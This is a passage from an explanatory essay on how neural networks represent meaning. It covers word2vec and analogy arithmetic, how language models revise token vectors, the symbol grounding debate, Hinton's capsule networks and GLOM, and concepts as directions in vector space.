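Hinton had to write out the family triples, but he explains to Mounk that a program that predicts the next word needs nobody to label the data, because the next word is already in the text. Word2vec, developed by a team led by Tomas Mikolov at Google, also learns from unlabelled text, by predicting neighbouring words. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* notes that each word ends up with a vector of a few hundred numbers, often 300.

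In the version called skip-gram, the program moves through a text and uses each word to predict those within a few places of it. Every word has two vectors, **v** for when it is the central word and **u** for when it is a neighbour. The model gives a neighbour *c* of the central word *w* the probability

P(*c* | *w*) = exp(**u**_c · **v**_w) / Σₖ exp(**u**ₖ · **v**_w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the average logarithm of this probability over all the pairs in the text.

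The sum is slow to compute for a large vocabulary, so programs commonly replace it with an easier task, telling real neighbours from random words. For each real pair, the program draws a few random words *n* and tries to increase

log σ(**u**_c · **v**_w) + Σₙ log σ(−**u**ₙ · **v**_w)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the same function as in Hinton's units. Each training step adds a small multiple of the following to **v**_w:

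(1 − σ(**u**_c · **v**_w)) **u**_c − Σₙ σ(**u**ₙ · **v**_w) **u**ₙ

The central word's vector moves towards the vector of its actual neighbour and away from those of the random words. The better the model already predicts a pair, the smaller the step. *Motel* and *hotel* both occur near "room", "night" and "booked", so their vectors move towards the same neighbours' vectors and end up close together, even if no sentence contains both words.

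Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 where this process leads. With enough dimensions and *k* random words per pair, the best value of the dot product is

**u**_c · **v**_w = log [P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*))] − log *k*

The fraction compares how often the two words occur together to how often they would if they were independent. Word2vec therefore compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics, much as latent semantic analysis does, but without ever building the table. It also ignores word order, so with a window of one word on each side, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" yield the same training pairs.

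Word2vec became famous for analogies. Subtract the vector for *man* from *king*, add *woman*, and the result is said to be *queen*. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), trace the method to the "parallelogram model" of David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson, from 1973. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", it computes

**x** = **C** + **B** − **A**

and looks for the closest word. If the step from singular to plural is about the same for all nouns, *apple* + *cars* − *car* should come out near *apples*.

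There is a catch in the search for the closest word. Mikolov's team excluded the three words in the question, as their paper mentions in a parenthesis. Tal Linzen, a computational linguist, showed in 2016 how much the scores depend on this. Without the exclusion, the closest word was very often one of the three, and accuracy fell sharply. Some invented vectors make the reason clear:

| | king | man | woman | queen |
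|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dimension 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Here *king* − *man* + *woman* is (−1, 3, 0). Its cosine similarity is 0.80 with *king* and 0.73 with *queen*, so the closest word is *king*. The step from *man* to *woman* is short compared with *king*, so adding it leaves the result close to *king*. Once the program excludes *king*, *queen* is the closest word.

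The same rule can mislead studies of bias, as Malvina Nissim and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program cannot answer "doctor", so whatever it answers instead may look like a prejudice in the vectors.

In the invented example, the first dimension changes in the right direction, so the arithmetic captures something. But a correct answer is weaker evidence than it appears, especially for plurals, because *apples* may well be the nearest neighbour of *apple* before any arithmetic. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge such flaws, and that other geometric comparisons fit human analogies better than the parallelogram does. They draw only the broader conclusion that vector spaces can support analogy.

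### The path of a token through a language model

Word2vec gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, which is a problem for words with several meanings. Hinton raised this problem in a 1986 footnote, with "bank" as the example. To work out what such a word means, a network has to use the surrounding phrase or sentence. The family-tree network avoided the problem because no two people shared a name.

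One vector can serve two senses to some extent. Let **r** stand for the riverside sense of "bank" and **m** for the money sense, and suppose they are unit vectors at right angles. Their sum **b** = **r** + **m** has length √2, and its dot product with **r** is 1, so

cos(**b**, **r**) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

and the cosine with **m** is the same. Two random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine near 0. A value of 0.71 is therefore high, and **b** counts as close to both senses although they have nothing in common with each other.

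Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reported in 2018 that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, with more weight on more common senses. If the money sense has three times the weight, **b** is **r** + 3**m**, and its cosine is 0.95 with **m** and 0.32 with **r**.

A current language model starts with a blend of this kind and then revises it. Suppose the text so far is "the river bank was".

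1. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The number for "bank" might be 4,817.
2. The number selects a vector from the lookup table. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same as in any other sentence, say **r** + **m**.
3. The layers revise the vector. If attention to "river" adds 2**r**, the result is 3**r** + **m**, whose cosine is 0.95 with the riverside sense and 0.32 with the money sense. In a real model the revision is spread over many layers, and a single addition need not correspond to a sense.
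4. At the last position, "was", the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the columns of its lookup table again for this purpose, while other models learn a second table. The model converts the resulting scores *z* into probabilities with the same formula as in skip-gram, pᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ). If "steep", "muddy" and "closed" were the only tokens and had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
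5. The program picks one token, usually by a random draw with these probabilities. It adds the token's number to the text, and the process starts again.

The input and output of this cycle are discrete, but the values in between are graded. If the program picks "steep", the new position starts from only the number for "steep", and the 0.24 for "muddy" is not carried over. The model can still use the vectors at earlier positions, so the evidence about the river bank remains available.

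A model that reads from left to right may also process a word before the context that settles its meaning. In "the bank was steep", nothing before "bank" settles the meaning, and the vector at that position never changes in response to "steep". The model has to combine the two words at the position of "steep". It can therefore interpret a sentence correctly even if the vector for one of the words remains ambiguous.

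Hinton compares the process to fitting together Lego blocks that change shape to suit their neighbours. The vector for "bank" similarly changes to suit the words around it. According to Stellar Moments, the Hobart lecture described understanding a sentence as finding mutually compatible feature vectors for its words. Whether compatible vectors amount to understanding depends partly on whether they are about anything.

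### The grounding problem

Word2vec and language models trained on text alone learn about words only from other words. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that this could never give symbols a meaning of their own. Someone who speaks no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one definition after another and find only more unfamiliar characters. Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" is how a program's symbols could have meaning for the program itself, and not just for the people who interpret them.

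Harnad had classical AI in mind, and thought neural networks could be part of the solution. They would learn to recognise categories such as horses and stripes from sensory input, and the names of those categories would ground further symbols, so that "zebra" could mean a horse with stripes. A network that learns only from text gets no sensory input, so the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that language models face a "vector grounding problem" of the same kind.

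Hinton's families show how much relations can leave undetermined. We can swap the names in each of these pairs throughout the English family: Victoria and James, Arthur and Jennifer, Margaret and Charles, Colin and Charlotte, Christopher and Christine, and Penelope and Andrew. If we do the same for the Italian family and also swap "father" with "mother", "uncle" with "aunt" and so on, the complete list of triples does not change. A network that learns the list can therefore separate the men from the women without error, but it cannot learn from the list which group is which.

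English as a whole probably has no symmetry this neat. *Red* and *green* differ in their relations to blood, grass, embarrassment and traffic, and swapping the two words would have to preserve all of these relations. A large model may therefore be able to give every word a unique place in the pattern of relations between words. Whether a unique place is enough to make a vector about something in the world is a separate question.

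### Meaning from conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning mostly doesn't require a link to the world. They argued that much of a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to the other states of the same mind. People know what a postage stamp is largely through its connections with letters, payment and delivery. On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether its vectors have meaning. Knowing that the model learned from text isn't enough.

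Piantadosi and colleagues support this with an idea from logic that they call Church encoding, after the logician Alonzo Church. It means using the built-in operations of one system to reproduce the behaviour of another. A processor that has only whole numbers can handle fractions as pairs if it follows these rules:

(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*)

(*a*, *b*) × (*c*, *d*) = (*ac*, *bd*)

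A program that stores fractions as pairs of numbers, numerator first, adds ½ and ⅓ by computing (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6). Nothing in the pair (5, 6) makes 5 the numerator. A programmer could put the denominator first and change the rules to match, so that (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (6, 5), and the program would do the same arithmetic. The numbers get their meaning from what the operations do with them. In the same way, a vector gets its meaning from its distances and angles to other vectors and from what the network computes with it.

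This account of meaning belongs to a larger argument that human concepts are vectors. Psychologists have described concepts as typical examples, definitions, relations, and small theories, and have evidence for each. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can accommodate all of this evidence. People agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and the vector for *robin* can lie closer to the vector for *bird* than the vector for *goose* does. A phrase such as "items you'd take from your home in a fire" can have a vector in the same space as single words. On this view, people generate a definition from a vector when they need one. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each concept has one stored vector, which separate transformations adapt for judging similarity, listing features, or talking.

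The range of Church encoding also weakens this argument. Grids of blinking cells and binary trees can reproduce any computation too, as Piantadosi and colleagues point out, and so can Lisp lists. Being able to represent everything people do with concepts is therefore no reason to prefer vectors. The preference has to rest on how naturally vectors handle graded similarity and learning, and on their resemblance to patterns of neural activity, though Piantadosi and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the elements of a vector would correspond to synapses, neurons or whole brain regions.

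Conceptual role explains much of what people know about stamps, but it does not help with the two families. After the exchange, Victoria has exactly the role James had. Fractions have the same limitation, since the pair (5, 6) behaves the same way whether it measures cake or land. A defender of conceptual role can accept this and reply that most thinking does not depend on reference.

### Images and causal history

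Another reply is to connect the vectors to something other than text. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. It turns both into vectors in a single space, and training makes each image's vector more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. A caption about a dog therefore ends up near photographs of dogs. Skip-gram training is similar, but it pairs a word with a neighbouring word instead of an image with a caption. Piantadosi and colleagues note that CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. Given photographs of Victoria and James, a network could tell which of them has the beard.

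Text alone also conveys a surprising amount about perception. Piantadosi and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3 judged the similarity of colours, pitches, tastes and other sensory qualities. Its judgements correlated strongly with people's, and reproduced the circle of hues and the spiral of musical pitch. Other studies found that a linear map (multiplication by a matrix) can translate between the vectors of language models and those of vision models. If the two sets of vectors are already this similar in structure, a few links to images may be enough to anchor many words.

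However, an image is also an array of numbers when it reaches the network. A photograph of a dog differs from a sentence about one in its history, since a dog in front of the camera caused the photograph. The third reply is that text also has a suitable history. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what a word refers to depends on the history of its use. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms by "elm" because other speakers could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Linzen have applied this to language models, whose words come from people who used them to refer to things. A critic may object that a parrot's words have such a history too, and that a speaker must also intend to use a word as others do.

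Mollo and Millière require more than a history of use. They distinguish five things people mean by grounding and take the central one to be reference, the connection between a representation and what it represents. For them, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because carrying this information proved useful. They think training on human feedback can meet this condition. When people reward a model for true answers, the facts help determine which internal states training preserves. The case is harder to make for plain next-word prediction, which rewards agreement with the text whether or not the text is true. On this view, cameras and robot bodies are not necessary, and they are not sufficient either, because a system could have them without its states acquiring the right function.

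The same test applies to classical symbols. CATS in a Lisp program refers to cats because a programmer intended it to, and the program would run just as well if the programmer had meant dogs. If engineers kept correcting the program's rules to match how real cats behave, there would be more reason to say the symbol refers to cats, and the same reasoning applies to a vector. The grounding problem therefore gives no reason to prefer either format.

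## What is a capsule, and how does its vector stand for an object?

A face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each eye has a pupil. A program can record this as a tree with one node for each object and part. This is called a parse tree because linguists draw similar trees for sentences. A Lisp program builds the tree as it finds parts. For each one, it takes an unused pair of fields from memory, stores a description there and adds a pointer from the whole to the part.

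A neural network can't assign unused neurons in this way, because what a neuron stands for depends on its connection strengths, and these can't change completely with each new picture. Yet every picture has a different parse tree. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, gives this problem as the reason for inventing capsules. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint activity describes one object or part. The exact meaning of the word has changed several times since 2011, as Hinton and others tried different solutions.

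### A detector that reports a pose

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang introduced capsules in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) as an alternative to convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors at every position in an image. It then usually pools the results, keeping only the strongest response in each small area, so that the response stays the same if a nose moves by a pixel or two. In his 2013 lecture slides, *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously*, Hinton called this a "silly goal" and convolutional networks "doomed", because recognising a particular face requires the exact spatial relations that pooling discards. He withdrew this objection in 2021, conceding that the detectors at one grid point can together encode a position much more finely than the grid spacing.

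The 2011 capsule outputs the probability that a certain visual feature is present, together with the feature's pose, meaning its position, orientation and size relative to the viewer. If the feature moves a little, the probability should stay the same and the pose should change by a corresponding amount.

To learn such outputs, the network receives an image and a shift, such as two pixels to the right, and has to produce the shifted image.

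1. Each capsule computes three numbers from the image: a probability *p* and two coordinates, *x* and *y*.
2. The network adds the shift to the coordinates, giving *x* + Δ*x* and *y* + Δ*y*.
3. The capsule uses these sums to draw its own contribution to the output image and multiplies it by *p*, so a capsule whose feature is absent adds nothing.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the output and the correctly shifted image.

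No one specifies which feature a capsule should detect, or that *x* should be a horizontal position. But adding Δ*x* has the right effect only if *x* behaves like one. Hinton and colleagues trained 30 capsules on handwritten digits and found that the capsules' coordinates shifted when the image did.

Poses can be used to test whether parts form a whole. Suppose the mouth capsule represents a mouth at height 30, and the weights between the mouth and face capsules place the centre of a face 20 above its mouth. The mouth capsule then predicts a face at height 50. If the nose capsule represents a nose at height 45, and its weights place the centre of a face 5 above the nose, it also predicts 50, and this agreement is evidence of a face. If the whole picture moves down by 10, both predictions fall to 40 and still agree. Real poses include rotation and size, so the network multiplies matrices instead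 of adding heights. In both cases, the weights represent how the parts of any face are arranged, which doesn't depend on viewpoint, so only the activities, which represent the pose of this particular face, change when the viewpoint does.

However, a capsule can describe only one instance of its feature at a time. Nothing connects an *x* to its *y* except that both come from the same capsule, so a capsule couldn't keep the coordinates of two mouths in its area apart. Hinton and colleagues called this a serious weakness and proposed to reduce it by giving the lowest-level capsules very small areas.

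### Routing by agreement

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a network that puts the parts together. The network reserves each capsule for one type of object or part in one region of the image. It builds a parse tree by activating some of these capsules and connecting each mainly to one parent in the layer above. The length of a capsule's vector, rather than a separate output, now gives the probability that the object is present. The vector's direction gives the object's properties, such as pose, texture and deformation.

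An active capsule *i* multiplies its vector **u**_i by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each possible parent *j*:

**û**_ij = *W*_ij **u**_i

The parent's total input is a weighted sum of these predictions, often called votes:

**s**_j = Σᵢ *c*_ij **û**_ij, where *c*_ij = exp(*b*_ij) / Σₖ exp(*b*_ik)

The coupling coefficient *c*_ij is the share of its output that capsule *i* sends to parent *j*, and the shares of each capsule add up to 1. A "squashing" function then shortens the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction:

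**v**_j = (‖**s**_j‖² / (1 + ‖**s**_j‖²)) · (**s**_j / ‖**s**_j‖)

Finally, the network adds the dot product **û**_ij · **v**_j to *b*_ij and repeats the process, usually for three rounds. A prediction that points the same way as the parent's vector gets a larger share in the next round.

In an invented example, two parts, a nose and a mouth, have two possible parents, a face and a boat. Both parts predict the vector (2, 0) for the face. For the boat, the nose predicts (0, 2) and the mouth (0, −2). All the *b*_ij start at 0, so each part first sends half its output to each parent.

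| Round | Share sent to face | Share sent to boat | Length of face vector | Length of boat vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0 |

The votes for the boat cancel out, while those for the face add up, so more of the output goes to the face each time. If the mouth were above the nose, the two would predict different poses for the face. In the extreme case, their predictions would be (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which cancel out, so the face vector would also have length 0.

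Sabour and colleagues tested a small network of this kind on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.25 per cent of the test digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for a convolutional network with about four times as many parameters. When they laid pairs of digits on top of each other, the error rate was 5.2 per cent for the capsule network and 8.1 per cent for the convolutional one. They trained both kinds of network on digits that varied in position and tested them on slightly rotated, stretched or sheared ones. The capsule network got 79 per cent of these right and the convolutional network 66 per cent. They also changed one number at a time in a digit's 16-number vector and redrew the digit. One of the numbers almost always controlled the digit's width.

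Not all of this was due to routing. With a single round, the shares stay equal, so there is no routing by agreement. The one-round network already had an error of 0.29 per cent on single digits, so routing added little there. It helped more with overlapping digits, reducing the error from 7.5 to 5.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks together had an error of 10.6 per cent, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it years before. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the backgrounds, which were too varied for a network that tries to account for everything in the image.

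A year later, in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) went back to a separate unit for presence and replaced the vector of properties with a 4 × 4 pose matrix. They considered it unprincipled to force a vector's length below 1 to make it serve as a probability. Cosines were also a poor measure of agreement, because they hardly distinguish good agreement from very good. The new routing method looks for tight clusters of votes by alternating between estimating each cluster's centre and spread and reassigning the votes to clusters.

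This network misclassified 1.8 per cent of photographs of toys taken from many angles, against 5.2 per cent for a convolutional network with more than ten times as many parameters. It needed more than one round of routing, since its error rate with only one was 9.7 per cent. Hinton and colleagues also compared capsule and convolutional networks that did equally well on familiar viewpoints. On photographs from new directions around the toy, the capsule network's error rate was 13.5 per cent and the convolutional network's was 20 per cent. Others found the method hard to reproduce. A public code repository, *matrix capsules with em routing*, lists an accuracy of 97.8 per cent for the original and 95.4 per cent for the best of four re-implementations.

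### Why capsules did not scale

The 2018 paper announced plans to test much larger capsule networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network classified about 60 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly, while the best transformers and convolutional networks reached 90 per cent or more.

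Mitterreiter and colleagues trained networks with 121 capsule architectures to test whether parse trees form in them. In one set of experiments, the networks had five layers of capsules, with 16 in each layer except the last. Each capsule in the second and third layers effectively had fewer than two parents across the whole set of images, so it sent its output along almost the same route whatever the image. The lengths of the vectors also changed when the digit was rotated or stretched, although length was supposed to show only whether something was present. Every capsule in the first layer was active for every image, so these capsules probably didn't stand for parts that only some digits have.

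Many capsules also stopped working during training, and 63 per cent of those in the fourth layer were permanently inactive. Training changes a capsule's outgoing weights in proportion to its activity, so once the weights and the activity are both close to zero, training can hardly change either. Networks in which each capsule always sent equal shares of its output to all parents used all their capsules and classified better than those with routing by agreement.

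These experiments used the 2017 design with a slightly different squashing function, and did not directly test the clusters of the 2018 design. But Mitterreiter and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Paik, Kwak and Kim, which compared several variants and found that routing did not improve their accuracy. Researchers still use capsule networks in specialised work. *MSPCaps* (2025) reports the best results among capsule networks, and *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses the 2017 routing method to recognise fruit.

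Hinton reached a similar verdict in 2021, writing that "capsules do not have the signature of really practical ideas", such as transformers, "which just want to work". He blamed the decision to reserve each capsule for one type of part. If one capsule covers both car headlights and eyes, for example, it cannot predict whether the whole is a car or a face. If each has its own capsule, the network cannot use what they have in common, such as coming in pairs at the front of something. One-hot codes have the same weakness. A capsule's vector was a distributed code for an object's pose, but the object's type was still represented by which capsule was active.

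### Universal capsules and slots

A possible solution is to make all the capsules identical, so that any of them can describe any type of part. In such "universal" capsules, the type becomes part of the vector, and an eye and a headlight can have similar vectors. But if all the capsules are alike, nothing determines which should describe the face and which the car, a problem Hinton calls symmetry breaking.

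One of Hinton's examples of universal capsules is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues published in 2020. The network has a fixed number of vectors called slots, usually a few more than the number of objects it expects. They start with random values, which breaks the symmetry. Each location *i* in the image has a key vector **k**_i and each slot *j* a query vector **q**_j, both with *D* components, and the weight between them is

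*a*_ij = exp(**k**_i · **q**_j / √*D*) / Σₗ exp(**k**_i · **q**_l / √*D*)

where the sum runs over the slots. Each slot then takes an average of the locations, using these weights, and updates its vector. After about three rounds, each slot should describe one object.

The formula is nearly the same as in a transformer, where the weights add up to 1 across the positions that a vector reads from. Here, each location's weights add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for it. Capsule routing normalizes in the same direction, since each part divides its output among possible parents.

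Slots solve much of the allocation problem. The same slot can describe a cup in one picture and a lorry in the next, much as a Lisp program reuses a pair of fields. A slot's index is as arbitrary as a Lisp address, because if two slots swap their starting values, they swap objects and nothing else changes. However, someone has to choose the number of slots in advance. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, also object that a slot may end up describing more than one object, which a further rule must then separate. A single set of slots also gives a list of objects, without a tree of parts.

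### GLOM and its islands

Hinton's 2021 paper describes GLOM, an imaginary system that avoids the symmetry problem by giving every location in the image its own universal capsules. The capsules at one location form a column, with one capsule for each level of the part-whole hierarchy. About five levels should be enough. In a picture of a person, a single column might hold vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and the person, all of which are present at that location.

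A footnote states that an embedding is the activity vector of a capsule. In 2017, you had to know which capsule was active to know what kind of thing it had found. In GLOM, a capsule just holds an embedding. Its place in the network gives only the location and the level, and the vector contains everything else about the object.

GLOM updates all its vectors repeatedly, even for a still picture. The new vector at each level of a column is a weighted average of four contributions:

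1. a prediction that a bottom-up network makes from the vector one level below;
2. a prediction that a top-down network makes from the vector one level above;
3. the previous vector at the same level and location;
4. an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns.

The bottom-up and top-down networks have the same weights in every column. The fourth contribution uses a simple form of attention. If *L*ₓ is the vector at location *x*, the weight it gives to location *y* is

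*w*ₓᵧ = exp(β *L*ₓ · *L*ᵧ) / Σ_z exp(β *L*ₓ · *L*_z)

The attention does not use separate queries, keys and values. The number β controls how selective it is. Suppose a location on a face has two neighbours, one on the same face with a dot product of 0.8 and one on the wall behind with a dot product of 0. With β = 1, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31. With β = 5, they are 0.98 and 0.02, so the wall has almost no effect on the location's vector. The attention therefore makes vectors that are already similar more similar.

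If all goes well, the vectors settle into "islands". At the face level, all the locations on the face have nearly the same vector. One level down, the same locations divide into smaller islands for the nose, the mouth and the eyes. Each island is a node of the parse tree and lies within the larger island of its parent. The network does not have to set aside neurons for this particular tree.

Attention can be this simple in GLOM because the network only has to compare predictions. The mouth, the nose and the eye each predict a vector for the face, as they did in capsule networks. In an ordinary transformer, a possible mouth would need one query to find a nose in the right place and another to find an eye. GLOM can also revise its predictions, which were fixed in capsule networks. A circle that might be a left or a right eye can begin with a vague prediction, which becomes more precise as information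 arrives from other levels and locations.

Locations with the same face vector can have different part vectors because the top-down network also takes the location as an input. Hinton illustrates the idea with four pixels that share the code (*a*, *b*), where the brightness at position *x* is *ax* + *b*. With the code (2, 1), the pixels at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 have brightnesses 1, 3, 5 and 7. Similarly, one face vector can yield a nose at one location and a mouth at another.

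### Working versions of GLOM

Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022), in *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, built a simplified version of GLOM with two levels. Its "images" consist of ellipses, and it receives the exact position, size and rotation of each ellipse instead of pixels. Five ellipses form an object, such as a face or a sheep, so it is hard to tell from a single ellipse which object it belongs to.

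Given two objects at once, the network formed a separate island for each, even when they overlapped heavily. It failed without attention between the locations. It also corrected ellipses that Culp and colleagues had deliberately moved or resized. Given one object from a set of 20 types, it estimated the object's pose with an error several hundred times smaller than a standard autoencoder's, although the autoencoder had the advantage of receiving the ellipses in a fixed order.

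However, the islands needed a good deal of help: during training, the network was given the correct type and pose of the object at each location. Culp and colleagues showed that islands can form once something else has found the parts. Whether they can form from pixels without labels, as Hinton had proposed, remained open. The team also did not compare the network with a transformer, and says that such a comparison would be useful.

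Later attempts have had mixed results. Modi and Rawat write that an implementation of GLOM has remained elusive. Their own first system, published in 2024, learned by imitating a large pretrained vision model. When they trained it to classify images, its internal vectors became too similar to one another, and it failed completely at dividing an image into regions. They also report that an earlier system by another group took almost a day to train on CIFAR-10. More encouragingly, a 2024 study led by Modi found that islands can appear in a video transformer trained only for recognition.

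Their new version, "Modern GLOM", gives each part its own copy of the vector for the whole. After the network has finished, a program clusters these copies to find out which parts belong together. Modi and Rawat consider this better than slots in one respect, because the number of objects doesn't have to be fixed before recognition. But k-means, the clustering method they suggest, also requires choosing the number of clusters, so their approach only postpones the choice.

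One paper tries to prevent the vectors from becoming too similar by keeping a constant angle between the vector of a part and that of its whole, a constraint it calls a "canonical lock". The paper shows a face divided into five levels but leaves quantitative results to a later publication. Its small experiments use one vector for a whole and three for parts, and the parts end up at right angles to the whole after about 30 to 60 steps. Since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway, this is weak evidence that the method can find the parts of real objects. Five years after Hinton's proposal, no published measurement has shown that a GLOM network recovers deep part-whole trees from ordinary photographs.

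### Is the shared vector an address?

Hinton's paper compares islands with classical symbols. In symbolic AI, each node of the tree has a unique symbol or memory address, which is arbitrarily related to the node's content. In GLOM, the vector that an island's locations share "plays the same role as the address", but it is not arbitrary, because the top-down network has to compute the parts from it.

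Hinton sees an advantage in computing an object's parts from its vector. A simple Lisp description of a centipede needs a pointer for every leg. The top-down network can compute each leg from the centipede's vector and the location, so more legs add very little complexity, even if they change gradually along the body. If an object's left and right halves mirror each other, the network needs only a little over half the capacity it would otherwise need. An arbitrary address can't provide such savings, because an address such as 500 doesn't help predict what is stored there.

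The top-down network can predict only what follows from its weights and a fixed-length vector, whereas a Lisp address leads to whatever the program stored there, however unusual. Suppose someone has drawn a small star on one cheek of a face. If the face vector has no room for this detail, only the lower-level vectors at that location can record it. The star is still connected to the face because they occupy the same column. Hinton acknowledges this role of location when he explains how GLOM keeps the properties of different objects separate. A program could not list everything on the face from the face vector alone, as it could from a pointer. It would also have to find all the locations in the face's island and read the lower levels there.

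An address must also distinguish things that are exactly alike. Two Lisp lists with the same contents have different locations, so *eq* can tell them apart. Two identical cups in a picture have different vectors in GLOM only because an object's vector includes its pose relative to the camera. For solid objects this is enough in principle, since two of them can't be in the same place. The experiments with ellipses support this, because the network could use pose to separate two objects of the same type in some images. However, when Culp and colleagues plotted the vectors of individual ellipses in two dimensions, the vectors of similar parts, such as two mouths, could lie very close together. Some things, such as the two sevens in 7 + 7, have no pose, so their vectors would need to differ in some other way. Two Lisp cells or two slots can hold the same content and still be distinct.

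The Lisp symbol and the capsule's vector differ most when something changes. In the Lisp example, CATS stays at location 500 however many facts the program adds to its list, so every pointer to it remains valid. The vector of a cup changes whenever the cup or the camera moves. If another part of the network had stored the old vector as a pointer, that copy would no longer match. A network could compare only the components that describe the cup itself, but Hinton expects training to mix these with the pose, so a single number may depend on both. The shared vector resembles the phrase "the cup on the left", which identifies a cup without giving it an arbitrary name but may no longer identify it after someone moves it.

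## Does a network have one vector for each concept?

In a semantic network, a program can infer that elephants suckle their young by following an "is a" link from *elephant* to *mammal*, much as a Lisp program follows the pointer from CATS to MAMMAL. A specific entry that penguins can't fly overrides the general entry that birds can.

In a classical semantic network, a concept inherits properties through links to more general concepts. Vectors have no such links, but Hinton described in 1981 how a neural network could get the same result from the overlap between vectors. He returned to the idea in 2021 alongside his GLOM proposal.

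### Inheritance without links

A distributed code for concepts can have components that range from very general to very specific. In such a code, all mammals have similar values for the more general components, and Indian and African elephants differ only in fairly specific ones. What the network learns about a shared component carries over to every concept that has it. For example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also tends to infer that gorillas do.

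Here is an invented example with four components and one output unit, "flies", which switches on if its total input is above 0:

| | Animal | Bird | Robin | Penguin | Total input to "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to "flies" | −1 | 3 | 0 | −4 | |
| *bird* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *robin* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *penguin* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The bird component contributes 3, which outweighs the −1 for animals in general. Robins therefore inherit the ability to fly without a weight of their own, as would a thrush that the network had just learned to call a bird. Penguins also have the bird component, but their specific component contributes −4, so the network predicts that they cannot fly.

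Training tends to produce weights like these. Backpropagation changes only the weights that lead from active components, so each example of a robin, gull or sparrow raises the bird weight. When the network wrongly predicts that a penguin flies, the correction lowers both the bird weight and the penguin weight. Later examples of flying birds raise the bird weight again, but none raise the penguin weight, because penguins don't fly.

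The categories don't have to form a tree. A dog can share some components with wolves, as a canine, and others with cats, as a pet. If the two categories suggest different answers, the network adds up the evidence, whereas a program that climbs links needs a rule about which link to try first. But addition makes exceptions less reliable. In a classical program, an entry for penguins overrides any number of facts about birds. In the network, a penguin weight of −1 would have left a total of 1, giving the wrong answer that penguins fly.

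The table labels each component, which training does not do. If we rotate all the vectors and weights together, every total stays the same, but no single component stands for "bird" any more. There is still a *direction* for "bird", and the output unit can use it just as well.

### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks encode concepts as directions that add together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

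*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)**a**₁ + *z*₂(*x*)**a**₂ + … + *z*_M(*x*)**a**_M

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's vector for a text *x*, **a**ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, and *z*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly the text involves that concept. There are far more concepts than dimensions, but only a few of the *z*ᵢ are above zero for any one text. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon involves tennis, two players, England and a decisive victory, and little else. Peng and colleagues also require that the *z*ᵢ can be worked out from *f*(*x*) alone.

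In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8). Their sum, (2.6, 1.5), represents both "dogs jump" and "jump dogs".

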